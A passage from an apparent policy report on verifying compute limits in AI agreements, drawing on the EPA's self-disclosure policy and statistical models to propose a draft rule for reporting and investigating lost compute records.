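| Arriving | High | The machine worked without a log, through a local fault or on purpose |

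The last row deserves the most attention, but it doesn't prove cheating, and neither does a long gap in a vessel's signal where reception is good. The bug in Microsoft's logging agents would have produced the same pattern on every affected machine. Inspectors could check whether such gaps cluster around large training jobs, much as Welch and colleagues looked at where vessels' gaps fell. Clustering would be weaker evidence of cheating in a data center than at sea, because a bug like Microsoft's also destroys more entries on busy machines.

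A careful cheater would want to fall in the third row. A fishing captain can't silence the other ships in the area, many of which belong to rivals, but a data center operator controls all the neighboring machines and could stop the whole collector to make one hidden job look like a network failure. At least some of the neighbors would therefore have to be devices the operator can't switch off unnoticed, such as the verifier's own network taps.

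The power meters would need similar protection, and they would have to measure small groups of machines. A hidden job on 2,000 of 50,000 chips changes the site's total power use by at most 4%, which ordinary variation in the other work could easily mask. A meter covering only those 2,000 chips would show power use rising from idle to busy levels. All the devices would also need synchronized clocks, since a five-minute error could match a gap in the records to the wrong burst of power.

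Finally, the verifier would need to know how reliably records normally arrive from each site. Welch and colleagues were able to estimate normal reception for ships from the broadcasts of many vessels that had no reason to hide. A verifier could collect several months of data on losses and power use before the limits took effect, and again after major changes to the equipment. Operators might object that detailed power readings reveal how they train their models. Averages over 15 minutes would reveal less but still show a job that ran all night, though not one that lasted only a few minutes.

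## Why anyone would report: the US environmental self-disclosure policy

Brokers, truck drivers and fishing crews must sometimes report a failure that nobody else has noticed, even when staying silent might seem better for them. Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has tried to encourage companies to report their own environmental violations. Under its Audit Policy, a company that finds and discloses a violation can avoid most or all of the fine. Nearly 28,000 facilities disclosed violations between 1995 and 2020, according to EHS Daily Advisor's *A Look at EPA’s Audit Policy and Voluntary Self-Disclosure*.

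### What the policy offers

An EPA penalty has two parts. One takes back what the company gained by breaking the rule, for example by putting off the purchase of a filter. The other, called the gravity-based part, is punishment. EPA's *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000) sets nine conditions for waiving the punishment:

| Condition | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Systematic discovery | Find the violation through an audit or a compliance system |
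| Voluntary discovery | Find it without monitoring that the law already requires |
| Prompt disclosure | Tell EPA in writing within 21 days of discovery |
| Independence | Disclose before an inspection, lawsuit or whistleblower's report |
| Correction | Fix the violation within 60 days and remedy any harm |
| Prevention | Agree to steps that will stop it from happening again |
| No repetition | Have no similar violation at the site within three years, or in a pattern across sites within five |
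| No excluded violation | Have caused no serious harm or danger and broken no court order or settlement |
| Cooperation | Give EPA the information it needs, and hide or destroy no evidence |

If a company meets every condition except systematic discovery, EPA cuts the gravity-based part by 75%. Suppose a violation saved the company $20,000 and the gravity-based part is $100,000. The company would pay $120,000 if EPA caught it, $45,000 if it found the violation by chance and reported it, and $20,000 if it found the violation through its own audit and reported it. EPA can also waive the remaining $20,000 if the gain is insignificant. It generally won't recommend prosecuting the company but may still recommend prosecuting individual managers. A later summary, EPA (2021), repeats the offer of a full waiver for companies that meet all nine conditions.

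Some of these conditions would not suit an AI agreement. The 21-day deadline is far too long, since a data center with 50,000 chips could in theory finish eight forbidden runs of the size in the earlier example before its report was due. The voluntary-discovery condition would be self-defeating, because a loss found through the required checks of stored records would get no leniency.

EPA also applies the independence condition to whole facilities, so a site already under inspection usually can't qualify. If a verifier sampled records daily, every data center would always be under inspection. An AI agreement would have to apply the condition to each record instead.

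### When reporting pays

The standard economic model of self-reporting comes from Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. Write p for the probability of detection, s for the sanction after discovery and r for the sanction after a report. A party that cares only about its expected cost will report if

r ≤ p × s

With a 20% chance of detection and a penalty of 100, a party that stays silent pays 20 on average, so it reports only if reporting costs 20 or less. A party that dislikes risk might pay slightly more than 20 to avoid the uncertainty.

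If r is exactly 20, a violation costs the same on average as it did without self-reporting, so the rule deters as many people as before. The regulator saves money because it doesn't have to inspect anyone who confesses. Suppose 300 of 1,000 companies have broken a rule and the regulator inspects 20% of those that have not reported. It carries out 200 inspections if no one reports and 140 if all 300 violators do.

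The model also supports keeping some sanction for losses that are reported. Suppose an extra backup costs 15 and would prevent one loss of records. An operator that must pay 20 for a reported loss will buy the backup, but an operator that can report the loss without paying anything will not. The sanction can be small and need not be a fine, but it should outweigh what the operator would have spent to prevent the loss.

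A single value of r won't persuade everyone, because some losses are much harder to detect than others. Take an operator with 100 million records, a verifier that makes 10,000 random checks a day, and a penalty of 100 for any discovered gap:

| Records lost | Chance of discovery within a year | Most that a report can cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% | 3.6 |
| 10 | 31% | 31 |
| 100 | 97% | 97 |

At a reporting cost of 20, the operator would disclose the loss of 10 or 100 records but not of one. This matters mainly where a single record could prove a violation. In those cases, the verifier would need either more checks or a very low cost for reporting small losses.

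### Early repair, and losses nobody has noticed

Reporting can also limit the damage. Innes (1999), in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, points out that companies that report their violations always clean up when it is worthwhile, while those that stay silent clean up only if someone catches them. An operator that reports a deleted log early may still recover it from a failed disk, a customer's copy or a temporary cache, and can repair the logging system before more records disappear.

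Innes identifies a second advantage of self-reporting. If every violator reports, the government can threaten silent violators with a severe penalty that nobody ever has to pay, and the threat lets it do fewer inspections. This reasoning fails for compute records if honest operators don't notice their losses, because they can't report them and would face the severe penalty too. Kaplow and Shavell also mention ignorance as one reason people fail to report.

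Operators may prefer not to know whether they have lost records. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, argue that companies audit themselves too little because they fear that regulators will use the findings against them. A reporting sanction of p × s doesn't solve this. Suppose that checking a batch of records costs 1 and has a 10% chance of revealing a loss. An operator that doesn't check has an expected cost of 10% × 20% × 100, or 2. An operator that checks and reports any loss has an expected cost of 1 plus 10% of r. Checking is therefore cheaper only if r is below 10, half the limit in the basic model.

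Pfaff and Sanchirico propose making the fine depend on how hard the company looked for violations. EPA does this to some extent, since it waives the whole gravity-based part of the fine only for companies that searched systematically. It also promises not to routinely request companies' audit reports to start investigations. An AI agreement could reduce the penalty for a discovered gap if the operator had checked its records on schedule and the loss happened after the last check. Operators would have to send the verifier a hash of each check's results when they run it, as with the register of losses.

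### What companies disclosed

Companies have mostly used the policy to disclose paperwork violations. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared 137 Audit Policy cases from 1994 to 1999, containing about 3,400 violations, with violations that EPA found through ordinary enforcement. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the disclosed violations but only 17.0% of those EPA found. The average fine before any reduction was $5,674 per disclosed violation, compared with $17,800 in EPA's ordinary administrative cases. Fines in court cases were far higher.

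A few huge cases dominate these figures. One company, GTE, disclosed 600 violations at 314 facilities, mostly failures to report batteries containing sulfuric acid. But when Pfaff and Sanchirico counted only the first violation in each record, the two most common kinds of reporting failure still made up over 70% of the Audit Policy cases.

The structure of the fines may explain the pattern. EPA waives the punishment but can still recover the company's gain, so a company with a 20% chance of being caught saves money by reporting only if punishment makes up more than 80% of the total penalty. Paperwork violations usually pass that threshold because skipping a form saves little money. GTE's gain was only $52,264, and EPA waived $2.38 million in punishment. A company can save far more by installing pollution controls late, which would give it less reason to report. Pfaff and Sanchirico did not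 have the data to test this explanation properly.

If the explanation is right, it is fairly good news for an AI agreement. An operator gains almost nothing from accidentally losing records, so even modest leniency should persuade it to report. A state that deleted records to hide a forbidden training run would have gained a great deal, and leniency that still required it to give up that gain would not persuade it to confess.

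The evidence on whether inspections encourage disclosure supports the theory less. *Corporate self policing and the environment* compares 551 companies that used the Audit Policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with 551 that did not use it and were found to have broken environmental law. It finds no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased disclosure, although the model predicts that a higher chance of detection should increase it. However, inspections may have exposed many of the violations in the comparison group. Those companies would then have been inspected more than usual, which could hide a real effect. Large companies used the policy more than small ones, perhaps because they have more staff to look for violations.

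### What happened afterwards

Companies that disclosed violations seem to have behaved better afterwards, though perhaps only if they were already fairly careful. Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, followed facilities covered by the Clean Air Act, using inspection data from 1991 to 2003. On average, facilities that disclosed violations and committed to checking themselves afterwards had fewer accidents and other abnormal events that released toxic chemicals, and regulators inspected them less. Both effects were strong among facilities with clean records, but Toffel and Short found no evidence of either among those with poor records.

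*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short 2011), the later version of the study, also finds that disclosers improved and that regulators moved enforcement away from them. Toffel and Short treat disclosure as a signal that is risky to fake, because it invites a regulator to look at a company that may have more to hide. But a former EPA lawyer told them that the agency tended to see a disclosure as a "red flag", and two inspectors disagreed about whether it would make them more suspicious.

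Companies chose whether to disclose, so a new manager or better equipment might explain both the disclosure and the improvement. They also supply the figures on toxic releases themselves. *Do Environmental Audits Improve Long-term Compliance* (Evans, Liu and Stafford, 2011) found that audits at Michigan manufacturers had no significant long-run effect on compliance or on the chance of an inspection. The study covered audits rather than disclosures, so the results don't directly conflict. It also found that facilities with poor compliance records were less likely to audit themselves, which suggests that a voluntary scheme misses many of the companies that need it most.

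Continued inspection may matter more than a company's promise to improve. *Virtue or Else*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, describes Short's research on hundreds of industrial facilities, in which regulators got better results by watching companies than by warning them. These studies are fairly old, and none involved a company that disclosed the destruction of evidence about its own conduct.

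### A report as cover

The main objection to leniency is that cheaters can file reports too. A cheater might report many trivial losses to look honest, so that inspectors spend their time elsewhere. Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest that some companies used the Audit Policy this way, although their evidence can't confirm it. A cheater might also report the loss of the incriminating record and blame a failed disk.

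EPA's experience is more relevant to the decoys. When a company reports an illegal smokestack, EPA can inspect the smokestack to check whether the problem has been fixed, but an operator that reports a deleted log is telling the verifier that the evidence is gone.

A verifier can make decoys useless by never reducing its random checks in return for reports. Pfaff and Sanchirico suspect that companies disclose trivial violations as decoys, and they propose that EPA test this by announcing in some areas that disclosure won't affect inspections. A drop in trivial disclosures there would suggest they are right. Keeping the checks constant gives up the savings in Kaplow and Shavell's model, but checking a file against its hash takes little compute.

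Cover stories need a different answer, which Kaplow and Shavell give in a more general model. Violations in this model differ in severity, so a person can confess to a minor one to hide a major one. In the model's best scheme, the regulator still investigates some of the people who admit to minor violations and gives the maximum penalty to anyone who lied.

Suppose that a deliberate deletion costs 100 if exposed, a silent cheater has a 20% chance of exposure, and a reported accident costs 5. Silence then costs the cheater 20 on average. If the verifier investigates a share a of all accident reports and always exposes the false ones, a false report costs as much as silence when

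5 + a × (100 − 5) = 20

This makes *a* about 16%. The verifier would have to investigate accident reports almost as often as it examines silent operators.

In practice, investigators won't expose every lie. If they expose half of the false reports they investigate, they need to investigate about 32% of all reports. If they expose only one in ten, even investigating every report isn't enough, because a false report would carry an average penalty of 14.5. The agreement would then have to raise the penalty for an honest report from 5 to about 11. Keeping failed disks and command logs therefore helps honest operators as well as inspectors, because the agreement can penalize honest reports less when lies are easier to expose.

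The penalty for a false report should require evidence that the operator lied. If failing to prove the cause of a loss were enough, an honest operator with a ruined disk could face the maximum penalty for reporting it, and might not report the next loss.

Another defence is to withdraw leniency after repeated losses. Even if each false report has only a 15% chance of being exposed, a cheater that files ten has an 80% chance of being exposed at least once, provided the investigations are independent. But EPA's three-year limit would be far too strict for a large data center, where disks fail every week. An agreement could instead withdraw leniency when a cause recurs after the operator has claimed to fix it. A cheater would then need a new excuse for each deletion. Some false reports would still succeed, so a prompt report can lower the likelihood ratio for cheating but can't reduce it to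 zero.

### States instead of companies

The condition for reporting applies to states as well as companies, but the sanction for a state can't be a fine. The other parties could add random checks and also count the unexplained chip-hours against the state's permitted training. This would work rather like EPA's recovery of a company's gain, because a state that hid a training run behind a reported accident would still have used up part of its allowance.

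The penalty for silence can't be very large, since a state that finds it too heavy can leave the agreement. If the largest credible penalty is 30 instead of 100, a 20% chance of detection makes the expected penalty for silence only 6. Raising the chance to 80% brings it to 24. With random checks against hashes, that would take about seven times as many checks, which is probably easier to negotiate than a heavier penalty.

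States also have reasons for silence that EPA's leniency doesn't address. A report might reveal the location of a military site or a weakness that hackers could exploit. Writing c for this harm, a state reports only if

r + c ≤ p × s

If staying silent would do a state 24 units of harm and reporting would do 30 units of harm to its security, even complete leniency won't persuade it to report. The agreement has to reduce the harm from reporting, for example by requiring only the missing hashes at first and letting the state explain the cause later. EPA publishes its settlements but lets companies claim confidentiality for business information. A neutral verifier could similarly withhold a state's reports from other governments. If two rivals inspect each other directly, however, each report goes to the rival, and a state can protect itself only by putting less in it.

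A state may also fear that admitting a loss will make it look incompetent or guilty. This fear should matter less if every data center sends a list of missing hashes each night, because its rival will send them too.

Finally, EPA's promise of leniency is only guidance, so the agency can depart from it in a particular case and companies can't enforce it in court. Pfaff and Sanchirico note that critics see this as a weakness even within one country. A government would have more reason than a company to worry, because a rival could accept its report and then treat it as a confession. An AI agreement would therefore need to set the consequences of a reported loss in advance and specify what evidence would justify withdrawing leniency.

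## What the cases share, and a draft rule for AI agreements

Rival governments need a written rule if they want to agree in advance on what happens when a record is lost. Existing rules contain most of the parts, but none would work for compute records without changes.

### The rules compared

| Rule | Who sets the tolerance | What triggers notice | Deadline | Substitute record | If nobody reports the loss |
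|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed AI verification system | The two sides agree a fault rate, but none for lost records | No duty to report | None | Data regenerated from surviving inputs | The operator fails the check outright |
| Nuclear safeguards | The state and the IAEA | A suspected loss above the limit, or an unexpected change in containment | "Without delay" | New measurements and the plant's operating records | The IAEA's board can refer the state to the Security Council |
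| GDPR | Legislators, though the company judges the risk first | Any breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours after awareness | Backups | Fines |
| US brokers | The SEC | Books missing or not current | The same day, with a plan 48 hours later | Audit trail or second copy | Censure or fines |
| US trucks | Federal regulators | A fault that affects the recording of hours | 24 hours to tell the company, eight days to repair | Paper log | Penalties for driver and company |
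| EU fishing vessels (2011 rule) | EU law | Tracker failure | A position every four hours | Manual position reports | National penalties |
| EPA Audit Policy | EPA | The company finds its own violation | 21 days | None | The full penalty |

Only the nuclear rules set a numerical limit on how much may go missing. The broker and truck rules set deadlines and repair times instead, presumably because no regulator knows how many entries a ledger or a driver's log should contain. With commitments, an AI verifier would know how many records should exist, so an agreement can also limit the percentage that may go missing.

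Reporting deadlines are mostly shorter where harm could follow sooner. A fishing crew has four hours to report, while a company that finds an old paperwork violation has 21 days. The exception is the nuclear rule, which is meant to prevent the worst harm but has no fixed deadline. Iran still has not sent the report it has owed under that rule since June 2025.

The nuclear, privacy and broker rules all require a first notice before anyone has established the cause. This is probably the most useful feature to copy, because the evidence about a digital loss can disappear within days.

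Fines are harder to copy between rivals, so an AI agreement needs consequences that the verifier can apply itself or that follow automatically.

### A draft rule

The following example rule is for a site with 100,000 AI chips. No government has proposed it, and several of its numbers are guesses that the parties would have to replace with measurements.

1. The operator keeps three copies of every required record for a year, in at least two buildings, and gives the verifier a hash of each record when it creates it.
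2. Every day the operator checks that each record still exists, and every month it checks each record against its hash. Every night it sends the verifier a list of the hashes it can no longer match.
3. If a logging system fails, or one cause destroys more than 100 records, the operator notifies the verifier within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. The deadline is shorter if the affected chips could perform half of the site's yearly cap on unrecorded computing before then.
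4. The notice gives the affected commitments (or the affected machines, if no record ever existed), the time span, the suspected cause and the surviving evidence, such as failed disks, command logs and power readings. The operator may leave the cause open for 14 days, and it preserves the evidence until the verifier has examined it.
5. While logging is down, running jobs continue with an hourly manual record, and no large new job starts.
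6. The verifier makes 10,000 random checks a day, however many losses the operator reports, and investigates a random third of all loss reports.
7. A reported loss within the budget carries no penalty, but the computing it leaves unexplained counts against the state's permitted training.
8. A discovered gap in the records of a large job starts an inquiry. For other records, the first three discovered gaps in a quarter lead only to a question, and the fourth starts an inquiry and doubles the random checks for 90 days.
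9. Once a year the parties recalculate the budgets from the pooled losses of all sites, and twice a year they review the cap on unrecorded computing.

The budget depends on the cause:

| Cause | Allowance for one site | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Failed or corrupted storage | Ten records per million a year | Inspectors check the copies and repair times |
| Logging, network and software faults | 19 loss events and eight separate causes a quarter | An inquiry into all the quarter's losses |
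| Planned migration | None | An inquiry |
| Fire, flood or cyberattack | No figure | Inspectors investigate every case |
| Cause still unknown after 30 days | One record per million a year | An inquiry |
| All causes together | 10^24 unrecorded operations a year | An inquiry and extra checks |

The storage figure is about twice the corruption rate that CERN's old measurements suggest. Migration gets no allowance because the operator can keep the old store until the verifier has sampled the new one. A few thousand random checks would very probably detect the loss of even 0.1% of the records.

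Under clause 3, the deadline depends on how many chips lost their logging. It is about three and a half hours for 100,000 chips, about seven hours for 50,000, and the full 24 hours for 10,000. Three and a half hours is too short to write a careful account, so the first notice would have to be largely automatic.

Operators could also use a memory challenge, which Cankaya describes, to prove that machines are idle during a logging failure. The verifier fills a machine's memory with random data, then asks for random pieces of it within a time limit. A machine full of the verifier's data has no room for a model. Filling the working memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their built-in disks hours. To Cankaya's knowledge, nobody has yet shown that such timing can distinguish one server's memory from another's over a network, so for now operators would have to rely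 on the manual record.

Because the yearly revision bases the next budget on the average loss rate, a state can raise that budget by deleting many records. If nine sites each lose ten records per million and a tenth site deliberately deletes 200 per million, the average is 29 but the median is still ten. The parties should therefore use the median. They might also allow new equipment a higher loss rate for its first few months, when faults are most common.

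The AI companies could start collecting some of this data before any agreement exists. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log all its computing and publish a breakdown, for example every two weeks. Each disclosure would include an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. A year of these disclosures would give negotiators a better starting point than the guesses above.

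### How many losses should start an inquiry

A loss event is one occasion on which an operator loses records, whether it loses ten or ten million. Suppose that an honest site has six a quarter on average. If the events are independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and

chance of 13 or more = 1 − (the sum of e^(−6) × 6^k ÷ k! for k from 0 to 12) ≈ 0.9%

A limit that started an inquiry at 13 events would therefore trouble an honest site about once in 28 years.

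But one faulty update can crash several logging systems in the same week. Such clustering can push the variance, a measure of spread, above the average, while a Poisson distribution assumes the two are equal. If the average is six and the variance is 18, a negative binomial distribution, which allows for this, gives a 7.9% chance of 13 or more events. Each honest site would then face an inquiry about every three years, and inspectors would open about four unnecessary inquiries a quarter among 50 such sites.

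Raising the limit to 20 events brings the false-alarm probability back to 0.9%, but it also makes cheating harder to detect. If a state adds seven deliberate deletions to an otherwise ordinary quarter, the total reaches 13 about 47% of the time but reaches 20 only 7.9% of the time.

Counting causes as well as events restores some of the lost ability to detect deliberate deletions. The same negative binomial distribution can arise when a site has about 3.3 separate causes of loss a quarter and each produces 1.8 events on average. An honest site would then have nine or more causes in 0.7% of quarters. If the state invents a different excuse for each of its seven deletions, the site's count would reach nine causes about 84% of the time.

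The state could instead blame all seven on one software fault, which would add only one to the count. Inspectors would then have one large fault to examine, and all seven sets of evidence would have to fit it. The draft rule uses both limits, and together they would produce a false alarm in at most 1.6% of quarters in which the state is honest.

All these figures depend on the variance, which nobody has measured for compute records. If the parties set the limit before measuring the variance, they could easily end up accusing honest sites several times too often.

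### How much computing the losses could hide

A limit on the number of losses does not limit their size. Suppose that each of the 100,000 chips performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or 40% of a theoretical peak of 10^15. In a year of 31.5 million seconds,

100,000 × (4 × 10^14) × (3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 1.3 × 10^27 operations

A 1% budget would leave 1.3 × 10^25 floating-point operations unrecorded. That is more than the 10^25 operations of training above which the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. A 0.1% budget would leave 1.3 × 10^24 unrecorded. Faster chips would raise both figures in proportion.

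Koopmanschap and Barten define a compute threshold as the amount of computing above which a violation becomes possible. The cap on unrecorded computing should be well below that threshold. The draft rule sets the cap at 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU figure and about a quarter of the 2.88 million chip-hour forbidden run in the earlier example. If every logging system at the site failed at once, the site would reach the cap in just under seven hours.

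The cap also has to cover the whole country. Twenty such sites with a 0.1% budget each could leave a total of 2.5 × 10^25 operations unrecorded, and a state could move a half-trained model from one site to the next. A national cap of 5 × 10^24 operations would prevent an unrecorded run of 10^25 operations in a single year, but it would allow each site an average of only 1.7 hours of complete logging failure a year.

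The verifier could subtract any hours for which power readings or a memory challenge show that the chips were idle. This would give an honest operator a reason to maintain its backup evidence, because fewer hours would then count against the cap.

Any fixed cap becomes too generous as algorithms improve. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said many recent gains came from better algorithms, not only from more computing. Since June, Anthropic has recommended that regulation of large developers' models start at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure it had earlier called a starting point, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

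The parties need a measure of algorithmic progress to decide when to lower the cap. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, includes the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. If developers could reach last year's loss with half the computing, the parties could halve the cap. But this measure would miss progress in reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. Kaplan also notes that companies rarely share this kind of data.

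Suppose, for illustration, that algorithms become three times as efficient every year. After two years, the site's cap would have to fall from 10^24 operations to about 1.1 × 10^23. A 46-minute failure of all the site's logging would use that up. At some point the cap would be lower than honest operators can achieve, as the IAEA's 8 kg was at large reprocessing plants. The verifier would then have to rely more on power readings, memory challenges and other evidence that survives a logging failure.

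In a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called Anthropic's figures bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute, because unmonitored clusters might soon be large enough to be dangerous. A reply pointed out that Anthropic's statement covers most of the year's models and that the strongest may have used more compute. The worry is reasonable, but stricter error budgets at declared sites would not address it, because it concerns compute that no agreement monitors.

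### How far a gap should raise suspicion

Suppose a verifier puts the chance of cheating on a single large job at 1% before looking at its records, which should be complete. Suppose also that records are missing from 5% of honest jobs and 30% of cheating jobs, that honest operators report 95% of their losses before anyone asks, and that inspectors are equally likely to discover an unreported gap in either group.

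If cheaters report 20% of their gaps, then

P(cheating | discovered gap) = (0.01 × 0.30 × 0.80) ÷ (0.01 × 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.05 × 0.05) ≈ 49%

If 100 of 10,000 such jobs involve cheating, the honest operators have 495 gaps and report about 470, leaving 25 for inspectors to discover. The cheaters have 30 gaps and report six, leaving 24. A gap that inspectors discover is therefore about equally likely to come from either group, while only six of the 476 reported gaps, or 1.3%, come from cheaters.

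Much depends on how often cheaters report:

| Share of gaps that cheaters report | Chance of cheating after a reported gap | Chance of cheating after a discovered gap |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.3% | 49% |
| 50% | 3.1% | 38% |
| 80% | 4.9% | 20% |
| 95% | 5.7% | 5.7% |

In the last row, cheaters report as often as honest operators, so a report doesn't help distinguish them. The more leniently the agreement treats reports, the closer cheaters will come to reporting that often. The draft rule therefore requires investigating a random third of all reports and counting the missing computing against the state's permitted training, whatever the explanation.

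Even in the first row, about half of all accusations based only on a discovered gap would be false, so a gap alone is enough to justify an inquiry but not a finding of cheating.

The parties will also disagree about the starting figure of 1%. A rival's intelligence agency might start at 10%, and the same discovered gap would raise its estimate to about 91%. The parties could more easily agree on the likelihood ratio, which is 96 for a discovered gap in the first row and about 1.3 for a reported one. The verifier could publish that ratio and let each government apply it to its own starting figure.

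### Using up the budget on purpose

A state that knows the limits can deliberately lose records and stay just below them. Under the draft rule, it could have 19 loss events every quarter, or 76 a year, without triggering an inquiry, although an honest site would average 24 a year.

A yearly limit would catch this. If quarters are independent and have the same variance as before, an honest site would reach 48 events in only about 1% of years and 76 in about one year in 100,000. The draft therefore needs another clause that starts an inquiry at 48 events a year. In an average year, the state could still add 23 deliberate losses to its 24 accidental ones without starting an inquiry.

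Random investigations make it risky to fake those 23 losses. If inspectors investigate a third of all reports and expose half of the false ones they investigate, each false report has a one-in-six chance of exposure. A state that files 23 of them, each with its own excuse, has about a 98% chance of being exposed at least once. If it groups the deletions under five excuses, the chance falls to about 60%.

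The cap on unrecorded computing needs a similar correction. A state that used the full national cap of 5 × 10^24 in each of two years could complete a training run of 10^25, because training can stop at a checkpoint and resume months later. One remedy is a limit of 7.5 × 10^24 over any three years, which is half of what three full caps would allow. Honest states should rarely reach this limit if the yearly cap is well above their normal losses.

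Besides partial penalties, Baker and colleagues propose another defence, in which inspectors investigate suspicious sites more intensively. Because these investigations are costly, honest operators would try to stay well below the limits to avoid them, and a state that always comes close to the limits would be easier to spot. A partial penalty could also be a full penalty that the other parties impose with some probability.

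Suppose the other parties multiply a penalty of 30 by the chance of cheating in the first row of the table above. The penalty would then be 0.4 for a reported gap and about 15 for a discovered one. This deters a state from accumulating many small violations, but it also penalizes honest operators for losses they failed to notice. A deduction from permitted training seems easier to defend, since it compensates for the missing compute without implying guilt.

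These limits would matter little if another part of the agreement were far looser. Dean and Larsen argue that stronger auditing could keep the error in their breakdown of a company's computing to about 6%. For the site in this example, 6% is 7.6 × 10^25 operations, about 76 times the cap on unrecorded computing. That error may be acceptable for their purpose of verifying that a company has moved much of its computing away from improving its models. But a state that wanted to hide one training run would mislabel the work instead of deleting its records. An operator could also put unlogged work in the breakdown's category for idle chips, unless somebody measured the chips' power use.

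### Losses noticed late

The evidential calculation assumed that honest operators report 95% of losses before inspectors find them. Whether operators can do this depends on how often they check their records.

Suppose that an operator has lost 1,000 of its 100 million records. With 10,000 random checks a day, the verifier would find one of them about every ten days on average. If the operator's own checks run at fixed intervals and always find the loss, the results are:

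| How often the operator checks | Chance that the verifier finds the loss first | Chance of cheating after a discovered gap |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 5% | 49% |
| Weekly | 28% | 15% |
| Monthly | 68% | 7% |

The last column uses the assumption that cheaters report 20% of their gaps. With monthly checks, a discovered gap is hardly more suspicious than any other, because the verifier also finds most honest losses before the operator notices them. The daily check in clause 2 is therefore essential. Looking for missing files is quick, but reading every file to recalculate its hash could take far longer, so the rule requires that only monthly. Silent corruption would still often go unnoticed for weeks, so inspectors should treat a damaged file as weaker evidence than a missing one.

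Larger losses leave the operator even less time to report before the verifier notices. If a faulty script deleted 1% of the records, the verifier's random checks would find a missing one within minutes. The rule should therefore count a gap the verifier finds first as reported if it arose after the operator's last scheduled check and the operator lists the rest of the loss within 24 hours. A cheater could exploit this by deleting records just after a check, but it would gain only a day before it had to report the loss or miss the next list.

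An operator might also claim to have run a check that it skipped. Its nightly list under clause 2 would then omit hashes that it could not in fact match. If the verifier later found a record missing, and the storage system's alerts showed that the loss happened three weeks earlier, the operator would have sent about 20 false lists. The operator would also have to hash these alerts, since otherwise it could delete them too.

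### Disputes over the cause

Cankaya's goal of always finding either technical error or malice is probably unrealistic for lost records. If an operator has a failed disk and a plausible explanation, the question may stay open no matter how much more the operator discloses, and a procedure that forces a finding will sometimes produce the wrong one.

The draft rule adds a third outcome, in which the cause remains unknown. The loss then counts against the allowance of one record per million and against the cap on computing, but the verifier accuses nobody. A state that cites national security and refuses to give a cause would get the same result. Because the allowance is small, it could use this excuse only occasionally.

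Evidence from outside the logging system would settle some disputes. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe around the power supply of a single AI chip and recorded 23.4 hours of electric current. A detector built only from recordings of permitted activity (answering users' requests or idling) flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. It also detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted activity, usually within about three seconds. If an operator lost an hour of logs, a recording like this could show whether the chips had been used for training during that hour.

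The method is not ready for use in disputes between governments. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so the sensors would need their own error budget. The test used a small model on one chip, and the operator did not adapt its methods to the detector. The detector only separates training from other work, so it could not distinguish a forbidden training run from a permitted one.

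Kimpson also found that an operator could sabotage the detector while inspectors were setting it up. When training made up about 5% of the recordings used to set the alarm level, the detector missed every window of one kind of hidden training and raised no extra alarms on permitted work. Leaving a type of permitted work out of the recordings was easier to notice, because the detector then raised alarms almost constantly whenever that work ran. Inspectors would have to supervise the first recordings closely and repeat them after any major change to the equipment.

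Staff are another source of evidence. Baker and colleagues note that large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of people, and suggest that employees make routine private visits to an office the verifier controls, so that their employer cannot tell who has reported something. An engineer who was told to delete a log and blame a disk failure could report it during a visit. But a deletion may need only one or two loyal administrators, far fewer people than a secret training run, so a lack of staff reports would be only weak evidence that a loss was accidental.

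The parties would also need a deadline for resolving the dispute, because otherwise a state could prolong the discussion until the training run it was hiding had finished. A standing commission of experts from both sides could have 30 days to examine the evidence. If most of the commission's members did not agree on a cause by then, the loss would move to the unknown category. Either side could reopen the case if new evidence appeared, such as a recovered disk or a customer's copy that matched the missing hash.
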